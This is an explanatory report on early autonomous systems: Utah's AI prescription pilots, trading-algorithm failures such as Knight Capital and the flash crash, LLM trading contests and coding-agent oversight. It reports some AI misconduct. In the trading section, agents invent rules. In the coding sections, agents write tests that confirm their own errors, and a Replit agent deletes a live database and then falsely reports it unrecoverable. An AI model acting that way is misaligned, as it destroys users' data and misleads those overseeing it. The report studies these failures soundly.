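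Utah's results can't show how often the chatbot misses an unsafe renewal, because the reviewing doctors judged each request using the information the chatbot had gathered. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 requests come from patients whose condition makes the old prescription unsafe, and the chatbot's questions reveal 15 of them. A doctor who reads the same conversation will probably miss the other five too, so the doctor and the chatbot could agree on every case and still approve five unsafe prescriptions.

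A better test would compare a sample of the program's renewals with the patients' full medical records and recent blood tests. Doctronic could do this before expanding, at least for patients whose records it can obtain. In May the AI office considered requiring patients to provide those records or attend a video appointment for every renewal, but it recommended only that Doctronic encourage them to do one or the other and note the reasons of those who decline.

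The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's best argument was that many renewals already happen without a full record. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little review, and pharmacists in most states can dispense an emergency supply from the pharmacy record alone. If doctors would have missed the same failing kidney, the program adds no harm in that case. But the office concedes that pharmacists may know their patients and emergency doctors can examine theirs. It also concedes that up-to-date records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

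The office justified making records optional partly by saying that the drugs most sensitive to recent test results were already off the list. But later in the same document, it proposed requiring laboratory results for three of the anti-clotting drugs and a diuretic that were still on the list, so the argument fails for at least those four drugs.

### The cost of going without

Refusing to renew a prescription can also harm patients. The memorandum cites estimates that link failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. About 22 per cent of Utah's adults have no regular primary-care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

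Those figures greatly overstate what the pilot could prevent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including not being able to afford the medicine. If Utah, with about 1 per cent of the country's people, has 1 per cent of the deaths, these difficulties would account for about 375 a year. Expired prescriptions would cause only some of those deaths. People who don't take their medicine may be sicker or poorer to begin with, so a renewal wouldn't save all of them. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense up to 30 days' emergency supply of many drugs, which already covers some short gaps.

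Whether the program does more good than harm depends on two rates that nobody has published. Suppose it handles 100,000 requests, and 10,000 of the patients would otherwise have gone without their drug for several weeks. If it makes 500 more unsafe renewals than doctors would, and one in 100 of those causes serious harm, it would cause five serious injuries. It would prevent ten if one in 1,000 gaps in treatment causes serious harm, but only one if the rate is one in 10,000.

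The balance also differs between drugs. Going without a preventer inhaler can bring on an asthma attack, while an unchanged renewal is seldom dangerous, so inhalers are a good place to start. Stopping a blood thinner may cause a stroke and continuing it may cause a haemorrhage, so neither approving nor refusing a renewal is a safe default, and the patient needs a doctor quickly. A short renewal can keep the patient supplied until then. The AI office proposed a first renewal of 30 days for the three anti-clotting drugs, with a compulsory visit to a doctor at about 90 days.

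Utah said after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Evidence for eye screening is better. In a randomised trial that Wolf, Channa and colleagues published in 2024, all the young people with diabetes who were offered an autonomous eye test during a clinic visit completed it. Only 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. The trial measured completed examinations, not saved sight, but it shows that many patients would have gone unscreened without the autonomous test. Although the program misses one case in eight, it is better than a referral that most patients don't complete within six months.

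### Newer autonomous systems

Some newer systems make decisions where mistakes do more harm. In 2025 DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, gained European approval to rule out skin cancer without a dermatologist's review. Like ChestLink, it saves specialists from looking at patients who probably have nothing seriously wrong. But a missed melanoma can spread, and a patient told that a mole is harmless has little reason to have it checked again unless it changes.

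Utah has also approved Legion Health, whose program renews psychiatric prescriptions. It covers only stable patients renewing non-controlled drugs they already take, such as common antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. This is a narrower setting than Doctronic's, but a patient who seemed stable may have become suicidal. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the program must hand over any case with signs of self-harm, mania or worsening symptoms, and a clinician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, so a request on Friday evening might wait until Monday or later, which is too long for someone in danger.

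In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, from Nolla Health, is the state's first in which AI starts a treatment. It costs patients from $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). It may run for 12 months from the day it opens to customers (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

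A first prescription for acne cream may be safer to automate than the tenth renewal of a blood thinner. Starting a drug probably involves more hard decisions than renewing one, because no clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the treatment. But most mistakes with an acne cream do little harm. The skin gets sore or the spots remain, the patient can see it, and stopping the cream usually solves the problem. Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, is an exception because it can cause serious birth defects, so a developer should leave it to doctors.

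## Algorithmic trading: which orders and markets came first

Trading firms let programs act alone years before clinics or taxi companies did. A trading program makes a huge number of small decisions, and the firm soon learns how each one turned out by watching the price. The firm can also cap how much the program may buy.

### Carrying out orders before choosing investments

Firms automated carrying out trades well before they trusted a program to decide what to buy. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares at $20. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so its broker splits the order into thousands of small ones and sends them out over several hours. But selling slowly gives the price more time to fall for other reasons. Almgren and Chriss published a mathematical treatment of this trade-off in 2001. A program that splits the order badly might cost the fund 0.1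 per cent, or $20,000. If the decision to sell was wrong and the shares rise by 20 per cent, the fund misses out on $4 million.

Order-splitting programs were in use by 2003, when the trading firm Knight Capital stopped using one called Power Peg, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Quoting prices was another early use. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. In January 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing its best quotes automatically, starting with a few large, busy shares and reaching the rest by the end of May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used this staggered start to study algorithmic trading, which they found narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices mainly for large companies' shares.

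A mistake in a heavily traded share costs a market maker little because it can quickly sell what it bought. If the price typically moves 1 per cent in a day, the value of an unwanted $10,000 position typically changes by about $2 in ten seconds. A thinly traded corporate bond may take five days to sell, and over that time the typical change is about $220. The firm also gets far less practice with the bond, which may not trade at all on most days.

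Automated trading and its safeguards came later to bonds. In 2021 *Market Access*, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, described some firms that set no limits on orders before sending them to electronic trading systems, "especially for fixed income transactions". Automation is further behind in long-term investing. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) found that banks and hedge funds use language models to read news and draft memos, but still want a person involved in transactions with real money.

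This order fits the idea that developers should start where mistakes do little harm, but other factors could also explain it. A program can trade only where it can send orders electronically, and exchanges for shares and futures went electronic while dealers still sold most bonds by telephone. Firms also had the most to gain in the busiest markets.

### Hard decisions in a market

Most losing trades are routine errors. Hard decisions arise when a condition the program relies on no longer holds, such as accurate data, available buyers or unchanged market rules.

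Knight tested its backup systems over a weekend in October 2011, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had no way to check whether its systems were relying on stale data.

A program that sells shares steadily may have no rule for what to do when buyers disappear, even if it has worked on thousands of ordinary days when there were always buyers.

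A trading program can misjudge an unfamiliar market even when its data are correct. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency contest that periodically eliminated the weakest token but compensated its holders. When one token's price crashed in a test, the trading agents reacted as they would in any other market and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding on could have paid better.

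Handing hard cases to a person is rarely practical when a program is trading at full speed. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second will send 5,000 more while someone spends five seconds looking at one. Firms therefore depend on automatic limits that apply whether or not the program detects a problem.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for it.

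Knight's staff began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Installing in stages gave little protection, because the new code would not handle the programme's orders until the programme opened.

The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier but never deleted it, so on the eighth server the setting still switched it on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which then no longer stopped when an order was full.

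The market opened at 9:30 a.m. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well, even though going back to the previous version is usually a safe response to a bad update.

When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million (the often quoted $440 million was its first estimate). The following July it merged with a competitor.

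Knight had several safeguards, but none of them could stop the orders.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Warning e-mails | The system sent 97 before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them |
| Cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market | It did not cover orders received before the opening, including the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up | Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders |
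| Screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

Knight also did not check the orders leaving SMARS against those entering it, and it had no written instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

### Why the cost of one order misled

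Knight's trades averaged about 99 shares each. Buying 99 shares by mistake and reselling them for one cent less per share would have cost the firm about a dollar, so four million such mistakes would have cost about $4 million. Knight actually lost about $115 per trade, more than a hundred times as much.

The difference arose because the mistakes were not independent. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's own orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The more Knight traded, the worse its prices became, and it then had to sell billions of dollars of shares when other traders knew it was in trouble.

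If a system can repeat a mistake quickly, its developer should therefore count the underlying fault as one mistake and estimate all the damage it could do before someone or something stops it. An estimate based on isolated mistakes will be wrong. On that basis, Knight made one mistake that cost $460 million. High-frequency trading belongs at the low-cost end of Dhar's map only if a firm can reliably stop a fault before it repeats thousands of times.

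### The flash crash of May 2010

Knight's shareholders bore most of the company's loss. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the harm spread across the whole American market, although many of the programs involved were working as designed.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and it has traded electronically since 1997. The official investigation, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the fund's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

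That rule works on a normal day, when heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises in a panic, when buyers are scarce. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If panic raises the volume to 100,000, it tries to sell 9,000. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

Most of the firms that were ready to buy planned to sell again within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the contract and found that these intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The fastest of them traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three previous days, and had never been willing to hold anything close to 75,000 contracts.

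By 2:45:28 buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The worst falls in individual shares and funds were still happening. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level. With few buyers left, some of these orders were filled at absurdly low prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels, so a $40 share might have sold for $16 or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but they did not cancel sales at half the earlier price.

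What started the fall remains in dispute, although the shortage of buyers is well documented. Nanex, a market-data company, argues that the fund's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were of that kind. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

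When a market looks strange, stopping is usually the safe choice for a single firm. But if every firm stops at once, nobody is left to buy, and people who have never used a trading program lose money. A developer that considers only its own losses would still count a quick exit as a success. A market-wide pause is better than separate shutdowns because it stops sellers as well as buyers. Later that month, the SEC said it was working with exchanges on similar pauses for individual stocks.

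### Rules on both sides of the Atlantic

The American market access rule, 15c3-5, dates from November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires their controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The rule also ended "naked" access, in which customers sent orders to an exchange under a broker's name without any checks.

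Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when Power Peg started running again. Its staff had reviewed the firm's controls, but mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. Nobody asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. That was less than 3 per cent of what the fault had already cost the firm, so the fine can have given it little extra reason for caution.

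The European rules go further into how a firm introduces a program. Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, covering:

- the number of financial instruments it trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
- the size of its positions;
- the number of exchanges or other venues it uses.

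Limits on instruments and venues work like an operational design domain, and limits on orders and positions reduce the harm from a fault. The regulation's preamble calls for "cautious limits" even if the program has already succeeded on another exchange. This is a sensible rule for developers in other fields too.

Once the program is running, the firm must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It also needs a kill function, which cancels all its unexecuted orders at once. A kill function can't reverse completed trades, and by the end Knight's main problem was the shares it already held. The firm must also be able to shut a program down without creating disorder in the market, the danger the flash crash exposed.

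The European rule that would have helped Knight most requires a firm's system to disable a trading program after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The regulation's testing rules exempt programs that only choose investments and leave people to place the orders. A bad choice can lose a lot of money, but a person placing orders by hand can't repeat a mistake nearly as fast as a program can.

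### How a limit bounds a loss

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. It buys $6 million of shares every second. The table assumes that every order succeeds and that prices then move 10 per cent against the firm.

| What stops the program | Position by then | Loss |
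|---|---|---|
| Automatic $10 million position limit | $10 million | $1 million |
| A person, after 30 seconds | $180 million | $18 million |
| A person, after two minutes | $720 million | $72 million |
| A person, after 45 minutes | $16.2 billion | $1.62 billion |

A position limit stops the program in less than two seconds, so the loss no longer depends on how long people take to react, and the firm can work out the worst case in advance. To cap the loss from any one fault at $1 million, the firm would need a position limit of $10 million if it thinks prices could move by 10 per cent, or $5 million if it thinks they could move by 20 per cent.

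The firm still has to choose a realistic worst-case price move. A share price can't fall below zero, so a $10 million position in shares the firm has bought can't lose more than $10 million. But a price can rise indefinitely, so the possible loss on shares sold short has no maximum.

The limit must also count outstanding orders. If it counts only completed trades, and each trade takes half a second to confirm, the program can send another $3 million of orders before the limit takes effect. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. The European rules require firms to count each order as soon as they send it.

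A position limit alone doesn't stop a program that keeps buying and selling the same shares. Suppose the program buys 300 shares, sells them one cent lower and repeats this 500 times a second. Its position never exceeds $6,000, yet it loses $5.4 million an hour. A cap of 10,000 trades would stop it after ten seconds and $15,000. A fuller estimate is therefore

worst loss = position limit × worst price move + maximum number of trades × cost per trade.

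With the figures above, that comes to $1,015,000.

Firms can still undermine these limits through careless administration. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists recent findings of limits that were unreasonable for the firm's business and temporary increases that firms had no procedure for reversing. It also criticises firms for relying on several separate control systems without considering them together. If ten programs each have a $10 million limit and share the same faulty data, the firm could build a $100 million position without breaching any limit.

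### Language models that trade

In the trials of 2025 and 2026, language models mostly had to choose what to buy, the work firms have been slowest to automate. Language models are also too slow for high-frequency trading. The agents in Barton and colleagues' contest made a decision only every four or five minutes.

The start-up Nof1 gave leading models real money to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models received only numerical data and that no person intervened. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported the results, and ThinkAdvisor covered a later round that used American technology shares. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a trial in Hong Kong that used live currency prices.

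| Trial | Design | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency (2025) | Six models, just over two weeks | $10,000 each | Four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63 per cent |
| Alpha Arena, shares (reported May 2026) | Eight models, four two-week contests | $10,000 per model per contest | Six of 32 results were profitable, and about a third of the money was lost |
| HKU, mainly currencies (from April 2026) | Ten models, six weeks | $100,000 each | From a gain of 9.9 per cent to a loss of 15.1 per cent |
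| Barton and colleagues, cryptocurrency (2026) | 3,505 agents using one model, 21 days | More than 5,000 ether from users | At most 41 per cent of accounts in any active group of users made a profit |

These results are poor, but they are weaker evidence about the models' skill than they appear. The eight models in the shares contests traded the same kind of stock in the same weeks, so one bad fortnight could cause losses for all of them. The most successful entry made only 158 trades. A trader with a 51 per cent chance of winning each equal-sized bet would be ahead after 158 bets only about 57 per cent of the time. HKU also named Qwen as the most profitable model in one part of its announcement and Kimi in another.

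Longer historical tests would reduce the noise, but they don't work well for language models. If a model was trained on text about the March 2020 market crash, its simulated trades from that month aren't evidence of trading skill. Developers have to test on live markets, and small accounts make that affordable. The shares contests lost roughly $107,000 of the $320,000 they put at risk.

Some evidence is more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported promising decisions in a two-month live test, and found that changing the agent's design affected results more than changing the model inside it. In a narrower task, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Public contests could understate what the best private systems can do, because newer models may do better and a firm that found a profitable method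 would have good reason to keep it secret.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models for 50 days on shares and on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models that did well in one market did not reliably do well in the other, and a high score on a general benchmark did not predict success in either. A developer would therefore have to test a trading agent again in each market, as the European rules already require for conventional algorithms.

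Overtrading was a common fault. In one Alpha Arena contest, Grok and Qwen were given identical instructions, but Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. In the market that Barton and colleagues ran, every trade cost 2.3 per cent in fees, so an agent that bought and sold its whole holding 15 times would lose half its money even if prices never moved.

Barton and colleagues also had trouble with limits written into the agents' instructions. When they told agents to put "up to 33%" of their money into a token, some treated 33 per cent as a target and kept trading to get back to it. In early tests, 57 per cent of decisions to sell cited rules the agents had invented. Rewriting the instructions cut this to 3 per cent. The firm enforced the most important limits in separate software, which rejected oversized trades and prevented the agents from withdrawing users' money.

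Those limits applied to each account separately, so they did not stop many accounts from making the same trade at once. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The agents did not communicate, but they used the same model and saw the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Users' different instructions preserved some variety, since 93 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction. Barton and colleagues built and ran this market, and it had only 12 tokens, so the herding might be weaker elsewhere. But if large funds relied on a few models, a shared misjudgement could remove buyers from a much bigger market.

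European supervisors now pay attention to who supplies trading software. A briefing from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, concentrates on governance, testing and outsourcing. A firm remains fully responsible for software it buys and must know enough about it to comply with the rules. That will be difficult for a firm that rents a language model, because the supplier may change the model without telling the firm enough to decide whether to repeat its tests.

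## Language-model agents: why software came first

Language models have been poor traders, but programmers now let them write software with little supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions and found that nearly half were in software engineering, while no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Coding was a fairly safe place to start because programmers can usually find and reverse an agent's mistakes. It also suited the companies that build agents, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

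### What an agent does with tools

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent connects the model to *tools*, which are programs that can read a file, search the web, send an email or run a command. Suppose a programmer asks an agent why an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. The model writes a request to search the shop's code, another program runs the search, and the results go back to the model as text. The model then writes requests to open a file, change a line and run the shop's tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries another change. This continues until the tests pass, the agent asks a question or the programmer stops it.

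The programmer can approve each of the agent's requests to use a tool, known as *tool calls*, or let the agent carry on alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a developer doesn't have to give a more capable model more autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one that controls a whole computer may have to ask before each step. For work that requires expertise and where mistakes have serious consequences, Feng and colleagues recommend the least autonomous arrangement, in which the user plans and the agent helps on request.

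### Why many coding mistakes are cheap

Many software projects have automatic tests that run in seconds or minutes. A test for an online shop might place a $100 order and check that the shop adds tax only once. A law firm can't test a contract this way, and may discover a badly worded clause only when somebody sues.

Programmers also use version control, which stores every earlier version of the code. An agent can work on a separate copy, and the programmer can discard it if the result is bad. The person who asked for the change can often read it and judge whether it is right.

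Suppose an agent makes 100 faulty changes. Tests catch 70 of them, a reviewer catches 20 of the remaining 30, and the other 10 reach customers. If a failed test costs ten cents, a rejected change takes $30 of the reviewer's time, and a fault that reaches customers costs $2,000, the average faulty change costs about $206. Without the tests, a reviewer who still caught two-thirds of the faults would let about 33 through, and the average would rise to about $680.

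Tests help less if the agent writes them. An agent that wrongly applies sales tax to delivery charges may write a test that checks for the same wrong total. Tests that programmers wrote beforehand are better evidence that the code is correct.

Users' ability to judge the work may also decline as coding agents spread. Someone who has never learned to program can see that a web page looks right, but not that it stores passwords unsafely. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. It also reports that the proportion of projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

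### Other reasons for software's lead

The people who built agents were programmers, so they knew which parts of their work were tedious, could try a new agent the day they built it, and could repair it when it failed. A company that wanted to automate insurance claims would first have had to learn how claims staff work.

Code is also plentiful in public projects, often with a record of what each change was meant to do. Tests make it useful for training, because a computer can score a model's attempts without a person reading them. As well as limiting the harm from mistakes, tests therefore help models make fewer of them.

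Coding agents also save expensive labor. If a programmer's time costs $75 an hour, an agent that saves an hour each working day is worth about $1,500 a month. An agent that saves someone ten minutes on a restaurant booking is worth far less.

Pay and training data can't be the whole explanation, since law is also well paid and produces huge amounts of text. But lawyers don't build agents, so the comparison doesn't show whether software led because its mistakes are easy to catch or because agent builders understood it. Comparing well-tested code with untested code would be more informative. If easily caught mistakes were the main reason, we would expect programmers to have given agents freedom on well-tested code first. Anthropic's published results can't show whether they did, because they group actions by field and complexity, not by whether the code had tests.

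### What Anthropic found in a million tool calls

Anthropic used two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The 998,481 tool calls were a random sample from its public API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. These calls came from thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine each call only in isolation. The second kind of data came from Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, including a sample of 500,000, but almost all of that work is programming.

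The model Claude rated each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores within each group of similar calls.

| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask for them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
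| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls scored low for risk, while autonomy varied widely. A few groups of calls scored high on both. The riskiest group, which involved hiding code that leaks access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic suspects that many of these calls were security tests. The scores are useful only for comparing actions. Even relative to other actions, trading with real money had a surprisingly low risk score of 2.2, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

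Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a whole task may need dozens of calls, and if each had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-call tasks would include at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so many coding tasks may have none, while an agent that answers customers' emails makes them regularly.

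About 80 per cent of calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The second figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. It also doesn't measure how many actions a person approved, since the person might have set the task and then left.

A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Experience may also matter, since new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent.

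Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since people can't interrupt work they aren't following, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. An average can't show whether anyone was watching when the agent made its worst mistake.

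Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests it can detect some hard decisions. But 35 per cent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 12 per cent were because it needed a password or other access. Neither kind of stop means it was about to make a mistake. Anthropic also acknowledges the agent may not stop at the right moments.

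The longest one in 1,000 turns also grew, from less than 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users allow. But the same trend could appear if users were becoming less careful. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude also judged which of those tasks had succeeded.

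### How far the figures can be trusted

All the data come from one company's customers, and one of the company's models rated the data. The researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations because of privacy rules, but they checked the ratings against internal data where they could. If Claude misses a certain kind of risk when it acts, it may also miss that risk when it rates the action.

Reviewing an agent's tool calls one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. An agent may open a customer list, which changes nothing, and then send a file to a supplier, which is normal business, but the two calls together could leak the list.

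Counting calls also exaggerates software's share of tasks. Suppose a coding task takes ten times as many calls as any other task. If half of all calls were for coding, coding would account for only one task in 11.

### What 177,000 published tools add

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied tools instead of calls to avoid relying on one company's data. The study covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. About 67 per cent of the tools were for software and other IT work. Developers publish the tools in bundles called servers, and servers mainly for that work accounted for 90 per cent of downloads.

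These figures are higher than Anthropic's partly because they count downloads, not how often agents used the tools, and the people who download tools from programmers' websites are mostly programmers. On Smithery, a registry that also counts uses of tools hosted online, the software share was about 80 per cent.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's results, and its headline is right about the volume of activity. But Stein also cites a survey in which 48 per cent of 69 respondents said they used agents for technology, 44 per cent for finance and banking, and 42 per cent for corporate services. So agents may already be present in many fields but do far less work in them than in software. Many also have limited autonomy, since 68 per cent of those who deployed agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before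 a person stepped in.

The tools have become more powerful. Tools that edit files, send messages or otherwise change something rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months. The rest only read or analyse information.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used an American survey of how much workers say their decisions affect others. Most tools that take actions served occupations in the middle of the range, such as systems administration. But an occupation is a poor guide to how much harm a particular mistake would do, because the same systems administrator may rename a file and move a hospital's records. Medical tools serve a high-stakes occupation but may perform its less risky tasks. Stein found some that process images and none that authorise prescriptions.

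### Criteria for using an agent, and for refusing one

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to start with the simplest solution and keep agents for open-ended tasks. OpenAI also tells developers to judge a tool's risk by whether it can change data, whether anyone can undo the change, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved.

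Arora and colleagues turn this advice into a written record that a team completes before it builds anything. A task is a good candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- nobody can reliably list the steps in advance;
- the work depends on messy information, such as doctors' notes;
- the system has to act in other systems, not just produce text;
- someone can check progress before harm occurs;
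- the team can limit the harm, for example with approvals or reversible actions;
- the team has stated how much better than a simpler method the agent must be, and how it will measure this.

Some grounds for refusal override all six. A team should not use an agent if a fixed procedure already works well enough, if nobody can verify the results, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. It should also reject a design with several agents if the design was chosen only because it looks neat.

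Arora and colleagues reject one of their paper's two examples, an agent that would check proposed code changes against a style guide and comment on them. Its mistakes would do little harm and be easy to spot, but the steps are predictable, the rules are explicit, the system only needs to read code, and an agent would be little better than a language model that follows a fixed procedure. They approve the other example, an agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, even though its mistakes could injure someone.

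This is the reverse of what a ranking by expected loss would give, because most of the criteria test whether a task *needs* an agent. Despite its stakes, the hospital example passes the rule against high-stakes actions because a clinician must sign off before each discharge, so the agent isn't autonomous where a mistake would matter most. A developer choosing a first autonomous setting could use the criteria to discard tasks that don't need an agent, then compare expected losses for the rest.

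Requiring a target in advance makes it harder for a team to declare success whatever happens, but the target has to be measurable. For the hospital, Arora and colleagues suggest cutting delays and medication errors by at least 20 per cent over 90 patients. If one discharge in ten now contains a medication error, a 20 per cent cut would reduce the expected number of errors in 90 discharges from nine to about seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. The criteria come from the researchers and two experienced practitioners, and nobody has yet tested them on real projects.

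In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that people should work alongside agents in complex settings before developers try full autonomy. They point out that language models invent facts and misread vague instructions, and that it is often unclear who is responsible when an agent causes harm. These are good reasons to keep a doctor or banker involved, but weaker reasons to supervise every edit to a separate copy of well-tested code. Zou and colleagues concede that researchers seldom measure how much work this cooperation creates for people.

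Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they could slow work down without making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but people who approve hundreds of harmless steps do tend to stop reading them. It is better to require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage or can't be undone.

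### Where coding mistakes are expensive

Version control restores code, but not everything the code has affected. If a faulty program charges 10,000 customers twice, a programmer can restore the old version in a minute, but the business still has to refund the customers.

Ghanem's main example of why reversibility matters is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, while Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying it out. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then produced an incorrect message that the data could not be restored, but a rollback recovered them. If Lemkin had believed the message, a reversible mistake could have become permanent, so an agent's own account of the damage is a poor basis for deciding what to do next.

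Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. An agent that deletes a development database now destroys only test data, so the mistake does much less damage even if the agent is just as likely to make it.

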